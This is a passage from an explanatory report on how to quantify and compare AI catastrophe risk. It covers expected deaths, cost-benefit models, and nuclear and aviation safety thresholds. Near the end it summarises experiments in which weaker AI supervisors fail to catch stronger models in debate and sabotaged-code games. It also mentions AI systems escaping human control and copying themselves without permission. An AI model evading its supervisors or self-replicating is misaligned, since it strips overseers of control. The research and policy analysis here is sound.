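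The physicists also looked for evidence that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. From the Moon's survival, they calculated an upper limit on the risk over RHIC's planned ten years. The limit ranged from 1 in 50 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on how cautious their assumptions were. A team from CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, used the rate at which stars explode to calculate a limit of 1 in 50 million, which it called "a safe and stringent upper bound".

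Kent multiplied these limits by the six billion people then alive. One in 50 million became 120 expected deaths, and 1 in 100,000 became 60,000. Most people would ignore a 1 in 50 million chance of dying, which is close to an American's yearly risk from sharks. But Kent argued that RHIC would never have won approval if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that a tiny chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the equivalent number of certain deaths. So the CERN limit couldn't show on its own that the collider was safe. Alvaro de Rujula, who led the CERN panel, told New Scientist that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

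Multiplying did expose a mistake, though. In an early version of the Brookhaven review, the physicists wrote that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but that limit would allow 600,000 expected deaths. After Kent complained, they removed the phrase and wrote that they weren't trying to decide what risk was acceptable. They hadn't weighed a small-sounding probability against the size of the disaster, and calculating expected deaths makes that kind of mistake easy to see.

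Kent then worked out what limit would match existing safety rules. British policy on radioactive waste rejected any yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people. The equivalent limit for killing six billion people is about one in a million billion a year, and counting future lives makes it ten million times stricter. Kent accepted that some would find such limits "impossibly Utopian", but argued that more research before RHIC started up could have greatly lowered the upper bounds on its risk.

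The figure of 120 is an upper bound, and Kent stressed that the true risk might be exactly zero. Kapusta contrasts this with a lottery, which somebody eventually wins. If the laws of physics rule out dangerous strangelets, RHIC could run forever without making one. LEAP's figures, however, are experts' best guesses, and 1% is half a million times higher than the CERN team's upper bound. Kapusta also knew of no professional physicist who was truly worried about colliders, whereas many AI researchers are worried about AI. Someone who thinks Kent's concern was unfounded can therefore still take the AI forecasts seriously.

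### From deaths to dollars

A finance ministry can't easily compare 83 million expected deaths with the price of a research programme, so economists convert the deaths into money. They use the value of a statistical life, which they work out from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to cut their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, the group would pay $10 million and, on average, one fewer of them would die. A statistical life is then worth $10 million. Economists either ask people directly or watch what they do, such as how much extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

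Richard Posner, an American appeals-court judge, tried a version of this on RHIC in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). *The Big One* (Parson 2007), a review of the book, sets out the calculation. Posner took six billion deaths, doubled them to allow for people who would never be born, and valued each life at only $50,000, which made the end of the world a $600 trillion loss. He put the chance of the collider causing it at 1 in 10 million a year. Over ten years, with later losses discounted at 3% a year, the risk cost about $500 million. This turned the collider's net benefit of $400 million into a net loss of $100 million.

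Parson shows how easily the result reverses. If the CERN team's limit replaces Posner's guess, the risk costs $10 million and the collider is worth building. With the lowest Brookhaven limit, the risk costs $10,000. But Posner valued each life at $50,000, about a hundredth of the usual figure. He argued for a lower value when deaths are very unlikely, but Parson found his reasons unpersuasive. Restoring the usual value could raise Posner's estimate from $500 million to $50 billion. The same method can thus give answers that differ by a factor of five million.

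Shulman and Thornley use cost-benefit analysis to argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes, even if they care only about people alive today. They take their risk estimates mainly from Ord's *The Precipice*: over the next century, 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if it stays constant. They are considering catastrophes that kill at least five billion people, a far higher threshold than LEAP's. These estimates imply that an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe during the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

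They then cost a package of measures that includes vaccine research, a network to look for new germs in waste water, arms-control work and AI safety research. The package costs less than $400 billion over ten years, and they assume that it lowers the chance of a catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the package cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
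2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost even with a low value of life and a high discount rate. With the department's main value of life, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of half a percentage point, which the paper gives as a better estimate, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

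The argument depends on the package reducing risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend that figure by asking readers to imagine an enormous set of worlds that fit our evidence, and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and perhaps it is, but they offer no detailed model of how the measures would achieve it. If the reduction were below about 0.06 points, the package would fail their own conservative test. A minister who accepted the whole argument would also be approving mostly biosecurity spending. Of the roughly $320 billion they itemise, about $300 billion is for biological threats and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance.

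They deliberately leave out future generations. They say that arguments giving those generations overwhelming weight "overshoot" because a government would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to pay for projects such as self-sustaining underground colonies, and it would lose the support of most voters. They would count future people only as far as living citizens will pay to protect them. Five dollars a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion, which they think could build extensive refuges.

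### Jones's model of AI spending

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, looks at AI alone. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. How much to spend also depends on what the money achieves, so Jones, an economist at Stanford, derives a condition for the best level of spending:

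*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

Here *s* is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, *δ* is the risk of extinction, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending, *η*, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With a cautious *η* of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a *v* of 180, the right-hand side is 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

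Jones's full model replaces the guess about *η* with a curve on which each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. In the main version, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years. Money can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which brings the risk down from 1% to 0.67%. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion, so 15.8% is close to $5 trillion a year. Changing one input at a time gives:

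| Change to the main version | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5 |

The last row triples the value at stake to account for future people. There is little agreement on how much they should add: Posner doubled the value, and Kent multiplied it by ten million.

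Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was tiny or spending did too little to reduce it.

Jones's case is weakest on what the money would buy. Shulman and Thornley's AI measures cost at most $1 billion a year, and Jones doesn't describe projects that could use several thousand times as much. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, points out that most proposals for making AI safer also affect how it is developed, so spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on development. He put all AI investment at about 1% of American GDP. On that figure, Jones's main version would have the country spend about 16 times as much on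 making AI safe as on building it.

Lashkari also doubts the comparison with Covid-19 that Jones uses to make such sums seem normal. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. But Covid was plainly killing people, and the costs of fighting it were well defined, and neither is true of extinction by AI. Jones himself says there is little sense that 4% was the right amount.

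An official also can't put LEAP's numbers directly into the model. Jones's 1% is the chance that everybody dies, whereas LEAP's 1% by 2030, in the rapid scenario, is the chance that at least a tenth of people die, so the risk to each person could be as low as 0.1%. At that risk, Jones's model gives zero spending. With the other inputs unchanged, his equations make spending worthwhile only above about 0.24%, which at LEAP's 1% would require a catastrophe that kills about a quarter of humanity. The result for LEAP's 5% by 2050 is less sensitive to the death toll. That forecast implies a risk of at least 0.5% per person, and with a 20-year horizon the equations then give spending of roughly 6% of GDP a year.

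### What the average leaves out

De Rujula's complaint has some merit, because an expected death toll describes no outcome that can happen. LEAP's 10% means that either at least 830 million people die or the catastrophe doesn't occur, and a toll of 83 million matches neither outcome. A listener who hears that AI is "expected" to kill 83 million people may well take that as a prediction. An insurer can rely on averages because it covers thousands of houses and the good years pay for the bad ones, but humanity can't average its losses over many extinctions.

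Kent replies that this makes the average too low, if anything. People usually pay to avoid gambles, which is why they buy insurance, and he assumes that a disaster with a million victims is at least a million times as bad as one death. The risk should therefore count for at least the expected number of deaths. Putting a price on lives also avoids part of the problem, because it starts from each person's risk, and a 1% chance of dying matters to whoever faces it regardless of what happens to everyone else. Lashkari questions whether extinction is the same as the death of every individual, since anyone who values humanity's survival for its own sake will think extinction is worse.

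Multiplying can't make the probability more accurate, either. If the forecast is 100 times too high, so is the expected death toll, yet the toll sounds more certain than the guess behind it. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast of extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, so the expected deaths are 32 million or 249 million depending on which group is used. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report both medians in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* and argue for the claim in its title.

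Officials can rely less on an exact probability by working backwards from what a government already spends. Posner did this for asteroids. The United States was spending about $4 million a year to guard against a $600 trillion loss, which makes sense if the yearly chance of that loss is about 1 in 150 million. An official can ask whether the real chance is plainly higher than that without knowing what it is. Because forecasters disagree so widely about AI, this question is much easier to answer than what the exact probability is.

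But Parson objects that Posner's method counts the whole risk, when a government should consider how much of it the spending would remove. If no available measure reduces a danger, the government should spend nothing on measures, however terrible the danger. If a cheap fix would end it, spending more than the fix costs is a waste. A law that lowered LEAP's 10% to 9.5% would save about 4 million expected lives at the minimum toll, so a campaigner who cited 83 million in support of that law would be exaggerating twentyfold.

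A law might also make things worse. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. If they are right, multiplying the change in risk by the lives at stake counts against such a law. Shulman and Thornley count only the reduction in risk as a benefit, not the whole risk. Their figure of a 17% risk for the century makes a cut of 0.1 percentage points look achievable, but they use only the 0.1 points in the final calculation.

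### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that it is rational to believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in the idea that extinction must always be society's top priority because it would prevent so many future lives. Suppose a stranger asks for a grant and says his invention has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving the world. Using Kent's estimate of 10<sup>17</sup> future lives, the invention would save 100,000 lives on average, and a government would have to fund it ahead of most hospitals. Another stranger could take priority over him just by promising a longer future.

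Counting only people alive today avoids most of this problem. The same invention then saves 0.008 expected lives, worth about $80,000 at $10 million a life, and the government can turn it down if it costs more. A 1% probability is also not tiny by the standards of public policy. About 41,000 Americans die on the roads each year, a risk of roughly 1 in 8,000, and people don't generally call road safety a Pascalian concern. Jones told Gilson that even a 1% risk from AI would justify steps that are "economically large and meaningful".

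An argument based on a 1% risk also differs in that evidence can overturn it. When the stakes are astronomical, cutting the probability a thousandfold doesn't change the conclusion, because the probability multiplied by the stakes is still enormous. But in Jones's model, optimal spending is zero once the risk falls below about 0.24%, and Shulman and Thornley's package can fail its cost-benefit test.

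Narayanan and Kapoor object to the calculation even when it leaves out future generations. They write that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk would push governments towards "draconian measures such as stopping AI development". They are right that the arithmetic can lead to drastic policies, although ordinary cost-benefit analysis does that whenever a risk is large. This possibility is a good reason to check the 1% estimate and whether stopping would help.

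The comparison with Pascal fits better if 1% is only what people write when they mean "very unlikely". If the real chance of extinction were one in a million, the expected toll would be 8,300 deaths, and Jones's main version would give no spending. The comparison also fits some individual policies. A single law might have one chance in a billion of preventing a catastrophe that is 1% likely, and nobody could tell that law apart from one that did nothing.

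## Can AI risk estimates be held to nuclear and aviation safety targets?

An advocate can compare a 1% risk of AI catastrophe with the risks governments accept from other technologies, instead of multiplying it by the lives at stake. Nuclear and aviation regulators set written risk thresholds, which limit how likely a harm of a given severity may be. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, has applied limits of this kind to AI and concluded that it is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

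That multiple depends heavily on the choice of limit. LEAP forecasts a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. This is 1.4 times one British nuclear limit and about a billion times another, once the second limit is scaled to the size of the disaster.

### The limits and their units

The best-known aviation limit comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Under its 1988 guidance, quoted in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), failures that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour.

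This limit applies to each such failure, for example the loss of all hydraulic power, not to the aircraft as a whole. Regulators derived it from accident records. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faulty systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one accident caused by faulty systems per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share, or one per billion flight hours.

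Safety targets allow milder failures to happen more often. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that European rules for vertical take-off aircraft allow a minor failure to have a probability of 1 in 1,000.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets targets for the risk that accidents at a nuclear site will kill a given member of the public. Its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014) describes a risk above 1 in 10,000 a year as "unacceptable" and a risk below 1 in a million a year as "broadly acceptable". Koessler and colleagues give both figures per plant-year, but ONR's targets are for one person's yearly risk from a whole site, which may have several reactors.

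In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted two safety goals, which are not legal limits on each plant, that compare the risks from nuclear plants with ordinary risks. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents, or about 1 in 2 million a year. For people within ten miles, the added risk of fatal cancer should be no more than 0.1% of the ordinary risk, or about 1 in 500,000 a year. Since deaths among neighbours are hard to calculate, the commission's staff mostly use two simpler benchmarks per reactor-year: 1 in 10,000 for serious core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactivity.

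### How engineers show that a design complies

Nobody can test a one-in-a-billion limit directly, because an aircraft would have to fly for 114,000 years to log a billion hours, so engineers calculate the probability from failures that are common enough to measure. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1* (1982) describes the "top-down" method, in which engineers start with an unwanted event and work out how it could happen. They usually use a fault tree, a diagram that traces the event back through its possible causes to parts with known failure rates.

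Suppose an aircraft has three hydraulic systems and can land with any one of them. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a one-hour flight. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion, which just meets the aviation safety target.

But suppose one failure in a hundred has a cause that also disables the other two systems. The chance of losing all three is then at least 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the limit. In 1989 an engine part burst on a United Airlines DC-10 and cut all three hydraulic systems, and 112 of the 296 people on board died. Much of a safety analysis goes into finding shared causes.

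Reactor engineers build similar models and carry them further, estimating how often the core would be damaged, how much radioactivity would escape and how many people it would kill. In its safety case for the EPR, the reactor under construction at Hinkley Point in England, EDF adds up the risk from several sources, including releases without core damage, and compares the total with the British targets.

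Calculations of this kind don't replace judgment. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) presents its methods as a supplement to the "engineering and operational judgment" that any showing of compliance depends on.

British law also requires an operator to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), even when it is already within the numerical limit. ONR explains that an operator can refuse a precaution only if the money, time or trouble involved is "grossly disproportionate" to the risk it would remove. A site with a risk of 1 in 50,000 a year is comfortably within the limit, but its operator must still install a cheap valve that would halve the risk. According to Risktec's *The new safety assessment principles*, ONR's upper figures used to mark the limit of tolerable risk, but an operator can now exceed them with an extremely robust ALARP case.

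In a village of 1,000, a hazard that kills one resident a year and a hazard that kills everyone once in 1,000 years give each resident the same yearly risk. Regulators therefore separately assess societal risk, which takes into account how many people would die together. They usually use a chart with the number of deaths along the bottom and, up the side, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least that many. The limit is a line that slopes downwards, because bigger disasters have to be rarer. On the simplest version, ten times as many deaths requires a frequency ten times lower. Dutch regulators have used a steeper line, which requires a frequency 100 times lower for the same increase in deaths.

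ONR's societal target covers accidents that eventually kill 100 people or more. For a whole site, its upper level is 1 in 100,000 a year and its lower level is 1 in 10 million a year.

### Where Russell's multiple comes from

In a newspaper interview, Russell told Whitworth (2025, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*) that if a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year is acceptable, then the acceptable chance of extinction has to be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that today's AI systems exceed the acceptable risk by a factor of 100,000 to a million.

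He didn't give the yearly extinction risk he had in mind, but his figures imply 1 in 1,000, which is both 100,000 times one in 100 million and a million times one in a billion. Over a century, that adds up to 9.5%. This is close to LEAP's forecast for rapid progress and to Toby Ord's one in ten for AI, so the estimate behind his multiple is fairly ordinary.

Russell has also used a much larger multiple. In Koch's column *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Russell compares an acceptable extinction risk of one in 100 million with the one in ten that some chief executives acknowledge, and says we are off by a factor of ten million. That factor is correct only if the executives meant 10% *a year*, which would give humanity a 35% chance of lasting a decade. If they meant 10% over ten years, the yearly risk is about 1% and the factor is about one million. If they meant 10% over a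 century, the factor is about 100,000.

The meltdown figure is also doubtful. It was one in ten million a year in Russell's interview with Whitworth but one in a million in Koch's column. The American benchmark for core damage is 1 in 10,000, 1,000 times looser than the figure in the interview. Russell's numbers are closer to what designers calculate for the newest reactors than to what regulators require. If he had started from the American benchmark and still set the limit for extinction 10 to 100 times lower, AI would be 100 to 1,000 times too dangerous.

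Stuart Russell has a better argument for a limit of one in 100 million, one that doesn't depend on people's views about nuclear reactors. In pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said the risk from AI should be comparable to, or lower than, the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits about once every 100 million years.

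If anything, Russell's limit is too lenient. United Nations agencies projected that Chernobyl's radiation would eventually kill about 4,000 of the people most exposed to it. Extinction would kill around two million times as many, yet Russell treats it as only 10 to 100 times less acceptable than a meltdown. He has also suggested a stricter limit, telling Handelsblatt (2026) that the acceptable level for human extinction would presumably be "zero". A risk estimate can't be expressed as a multiple of zero, and no technology powerful enough to worry about could ever meet that limit.

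### One forecast, many multiples

To compare LEAP's forecasts with yearly limits, we have to annualise them. If the risk is the same every year, the yearly risk *r* that builds up to a total probability *P* over *T* years is

*r* = 1 − (1 − *P*)<sup>1/*T*</sup>.

LEAP's 10% covers the roughly 74.5 years from the survey to the end of 2100, so *r* is 0.14%, or about 1 in 700 a year. Dividing 10% by 74.5 gives nearly the same result because the total is small.

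The yearly risk implied by LEAP's rapid-scenario forecasts falls by about half after 2050. The median forecasts of 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 imply a yearly risk of about 0.22% until 2030, 0.21% from then until 2050, and 0.11% for the rest of the century. An annual average over the whole period therefore understates the risk in the years for which today's officials are responsible, though by less than a factor of two.

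If the event killed a tenth of humanity, LEAP's minimum death toll, each person's chance of dying would be a tenth of the chance of the event, or about 1.4 in 10,000 a year. The next table compares the 10% forecast with several limits.

| Limit | LEAP's 10% by 2100, in the same unit | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| UK, one person's risk, upper level: 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 7,000 | 1.4 |
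| US core damage benchmark: 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | 1 in 700 | 14 |
| UK, one person's risk, lower level: 1 in a million a year | 1 in 7,000 | 140 |
| UK, accident killing 100 or more, upper level: 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 700 | 140 |
| FAA, one catastrophic failure: 1 in a billion per flight hour | 1 in 6 million per hour | 160 |
| Russell, extinction: 1 in 100 million a year | 1 in 700 | 140,000 |
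| UK limit for 100 deaths, scaled to 830 million: 1 in 830 billion a year | 1 in 700 | 1.2 billion |

Every row uses the same forecast, so the largest differences come from how the limits treat the number of deaths. A limit on one person's risk ignores how many others die at the same time, so a catastrophe that kills 830 million people looks only slightly worse than what ONR would tolerate from one power station. In the last row, the limit gets stricter in proportion to the deaths, and the multiple grows nearly a billionfold. Kent derived the tiny limit for particle colliders from the same kind of scaling.

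How far the forecast exceeds a safety limit also depends on how much activity the limit covers. The FAA's limit of one in a billion per hour applies to a single type of failure. The forecast is 160 times that limit, but 1.6 times the limit of one in ten million per hour for the whole aircraft. Similarly, the nuclear limits apply to one reactor or site, while LEAP's forecast covers all the AI in the world. If each of the world's roughly 440 reactors only just met the American core damage benchmark, there would be a meltdown somewhere in the world about every 23 years.

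Russell's limit is for extinction, but LEAP counts any catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, so the 140,000 in the Russell row would be exact only if every catastrophe LEAP counts killed everyone. In that case, the multiple in the top row would rise to 14.

Using the slow scenario can reverse the verdict. A 2% chance by 2100 is about 0.027% a year, which gives each person a risk of at least 1 in 37,000 a year. That is within the British limit but well above the "broadly acceptable" level, so a nuclear operator posing the same risk could stay open as long as it kept taking every reasonable precaution. By Russell's standard, the same forecast is 27,000 times too high.

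Advocates and opponents can therefore each choose a multiple that suits their audience. An official given one should ask for the limit, the time period and the number of deaths used to calculate it. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports Russell's helpful suggestion that governments set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. Aviation regulators already do this by allowing minor failures to occur more often than fatal ones.

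### Targets and track records

A machine can meet a safety target on paper and still be less safe in use. Five power reactors melted down in the best-known accidents, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The world's nuclear plants have operated for about 20,000 reactor-years, so the observed rate is about 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year. That is two and a half times the American benchmark, and even further above the few in 100,000 that US operators typically calculate for their own plants.

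Five is a small number to generalise from, and no Western regulator would have licensed Chernobyl's design. But Fukushima fits the pattern of the DC-10, because one tsunami, far higher than the plant was designed to withstand, disabled the backup power of several reactors at once.

Aviation has had similar failures. Boeing's safety analysis for the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds if new flight-control software mistakenly pushed the nose down, so it rated this fault as less than catastrophic. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

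This weakens the comparison as advocates usually make it. LEAP's experts were guessing what will happen, including mistakes that nobody has thought of, whereas a safety target is a limit on what engineers calculate. It is fairer to compare their estimate with the observed rate of 1 in 4,000. A yearly risk of 1 in 700 is about six times that rate, but 14 times the target. Still, an AI company that announced it had met a numerical target would deserve some suspicion, since experienced engineers with decades of data have been far too optimistic.

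### A guess next to a calculation

Russell testified that he couldn't tell where the widely quoted estimates of AI risk came from, and that putting a percentage on the risk is very hard, partly because nobody understands how the systems work. A forecaster who says 10% can't defend the number piece by piece, as an engineer can defend a fault tree with data on how often a valve sticks. AI systems also don't fail independently as well-separated pumps do. Copies of one model share every flaw, so using a second copy to check the first may add little protection.

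Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, makes the more basic objection that the hazard is too vague for serious analysis. Risk analysts often define risk as the product of a hazard, the things exposed to it and how vulnerable they are. Human lives are a clear enough exposure, but Benthall says the only hazard named is "AI".

He is right that nobody could draw a fault tree for "AI". The objection is weaker against LEAP, whose question specified an outcome and a death toll. Researchers can also choose a narrower hazard, such as a model that helps an amateur make a dangerous virus, and trace how it would lead to deaths. But that produces a separate estimate for each hazard, and their sum would omit any route to disaster that nobody had listed.

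Some conclusions hold even if the forecasts are badly wrong, including that AI's risk exceeds Russell's limit. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the worried group put it at 20%. Annualised, these estimates are roughly 1,600 and 290,000 times the limit.

If such a catastrophe killed everyone, the worried group's estimate would be 29 times the British (ONR) limit on one person's risk, while the sceptics' would be about a sixth of it. An official who adopts ONR's limit therefore has to decide which group is right, but one who adopts Russell's limit doesn't.

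Russell's limit is so strict, though, that no forecast could show that AI meets it. A forecaster would have to be more than 99.9999% sure that AI won't cause extinction by 2100, and nobody has a track record that would justify such confidence. Only an argument from the system's design could show that AI meets the limit, just as physicists argued from known laws that a collider couldn't destroy the Earth.

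According to Koch, Russell would make developers prove that the risk of losing control is below a fixed threshold before they release a product. This seems to be what he really wants. He also testified that nothing the chief executives and other experts have said suggests the risk is close to one in 100 million. That claim is much easier to defend than "a million times too dangerous" because it doesn't require an estimate of the risk. But Russell would still have to answer LeCun's complaint that nobody can prove a machine safe before knowing how to build it.

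### What people get in return

Safety limits also reflect a technology's benefits. The British system grew out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear plant. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Frank Layfield, asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) to publish guidelines on tolerable risk. The guidelines (HSE, 1988) distinguished tolerable risks from acceptable ones. People tolerate a risk when they are willing to live with it to gain some benefit and trust that somebody is controlling it.

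A risk limit for reactors reflects the benefits of electricity. If AI could cure most cancers, people might reasonably tolerate more risk from it than from a nuclear power station, since there are other ways to generate electricity. They might tolerate less if AI mainly produced advertising and fake videos. Russell's asteroid standard doesn't account for benefits, because nobody gains anything from an asteroid. In Koch's account, Russell acknowledges the role of benefits in nuclear power, where the public accepts a small risk because "the benefit is clear and the safeguards quantifiable".

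However, a limit on individual risk protects the person who lives next to a power station even if the government judges that the total benefits outweigh that person's death. With AI, everyone on Earth is exposed to the risk, including people who may never use it. The concern about fairness behind the British limit would also support some limit on AI risk, even if the benefits were enormous.

### Risk thresholds in AI policy

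Governments and AI companies have started to adopt risk thresholds, but few are written as probabilities. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable". The agreement let them base that point on what a model can do rather than how likely it is to cause harm. Under the European Union's AI Act, models whose training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, a measure of computing power, count as posing "systemic risk" and face stricter rules.

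Koessler and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, compare these options. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, so they would use it only to select models for closer inspection. Tests of a model's capabilities are a better guide. A risk threshold is set in terms of what people care about, but estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. They therefore advise companies to state a risk threshold, use it to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous, and rely mainly on capability tests.

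In a hypothetical example, a government decides that one AI model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a man-made pandemic. Analysts estimate that ten groups a year will try to make a pathogen, and that one success in ten would start a pandemic. The model can then raise each group's chance of success by at most 0.01 percentage points, because 10 × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.0001.

The company can't realistically test for an effect that small. Even if amateurs never succeeded without the model, about 30,000 of them would have to try with its help, and all fail, before anyone could be 95% confident that their success rate was below 1 in 10,000. So the company tests something easier to measure, such as whether the model can guide a beginner through the hardest steps. The risk threshold explains why this capability matters, but the test result triggers extra safeguards.

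American nuclear regulators already use risk targets indirectly, to decide which safety measures are adequate. Koessler and colleagues add that a risk threshold should inform a decision but not determine it, at least until the estimates improve. That caution is hard to reconcile with telling officials that AI risk exceeds the limit by an exact factor.

They also see advantages in writing a threshold down early. A company that has to name its limit before testing a model will find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But the company then has a reason to produce a low estimate.

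Other specialists share that worry. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) questioned 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society. The experts generally agreed that companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold, and that there are no reliable ways to estimate those risks. They wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce, and they didn't want either companies or governments to set them alone. They reached no consensus on how to justify a particular threshold; the options included borrowing one from another industry. The experts weren't directly asked whether thresholds are a good idea for AI, so the results may overstate support for them.

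Even the first steps of a nuclear-style safety case are often missing in AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation. It finds that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, and that methods for anticipating misuse are immature. An engineer who hasn't listed the ways a reactor can fail can't build a fault tree, and so has no probability to compare with a safety target. The paper also warns that some emerging AI safety practices may undermine established risk management instead of extending it.

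Russell would avoid relying on probabilities by banning specific behaviour, such as a system copying itself without permission or advising terrorists on biological weapons. He told Handelsblatt that "safe" is easy to define for an aircraft, which shouldn't touch the ground unintentionally, but hard to define for a system with countless uses. A regulator can recognise a breach of such a ban without an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. But no developer can guarantee that a model will never do something, so the regulator would still have to decide how much evidence of compliance is enough.

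### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist behind the asteroid analogy, nevertheless proposed in 2025 that AI companies estimate the "Compton constant", the probability that a race to build AI as capable as people ends with humanity losing control of it. He named it after Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project. Before the first test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In an interview published in 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the odds of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million.

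*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Tegmark and three colleagues, tries to base such an estimate on experiments. It studies a plan to have weaker, trusted AI systems supervise stronger ones. The team set models of different abilities against each other in four games, including a debate and a contest to spot sabotaged code, and rated them on the scale used for chess players. They calculated that when the stronger system was rated 400 points above its supervisor, supervision would succeed 52% of the time in the debate game and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three. Tegmark's own estimate of the Compton constant is above 90%.

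That probability is at least 300,000 times Compton's limit. It applies to a single event, the arrival of very capable AI, and has no yearly rate, so the comparison avoids the mistake in Russell's larger multiple. The probability isn't comparable with LEAP's 10%, because people could lose control of AI without a tenth of them dying.

Unlike most p(doom) figures, the experiments provide a measured failure rate that other researchers can check. But using that rate to estimate the probability of losing control of the world is still a matter of judgment. It means assuming that companies would rely on this kind of supervision, that the games resemble real attempts to escape it, and that no other safeguard would work.

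Compton's colleagues had a much firmer basis for their answer, because they could calculate that burning nitrogen would lose heat too fast for the fire to spread. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, later insisted that the odds had never been three in a million, because the physics made ignition impossible.

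## What happens to a small probability when it is put as "if this, then that"?

The multiples of safety targets were all calculated from LEAP's 10% forecast, which applies only if AI equals the best humans by 2030. An official who doubts that it will can fairly ask how far that doubt lowers the 10%. Advocates have four devices that depend on an "if", and each requires something different of that official.

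| Device | Example | What the official has to believe | What the official has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional forecast | LEAP's 10% by 2100 if progress is rapid | The number is about right for a world of rapid progress | Judge how likely that world is |
| Narrative scenario | *AI 2027*, a story about the next few years | Events could go roughly this way | Look for decisions that would change the ending |
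| Reasonable worst case | A pandemic that makes half of Britain ill | It is plausible, even if unlikely | Prepare to cope with it |
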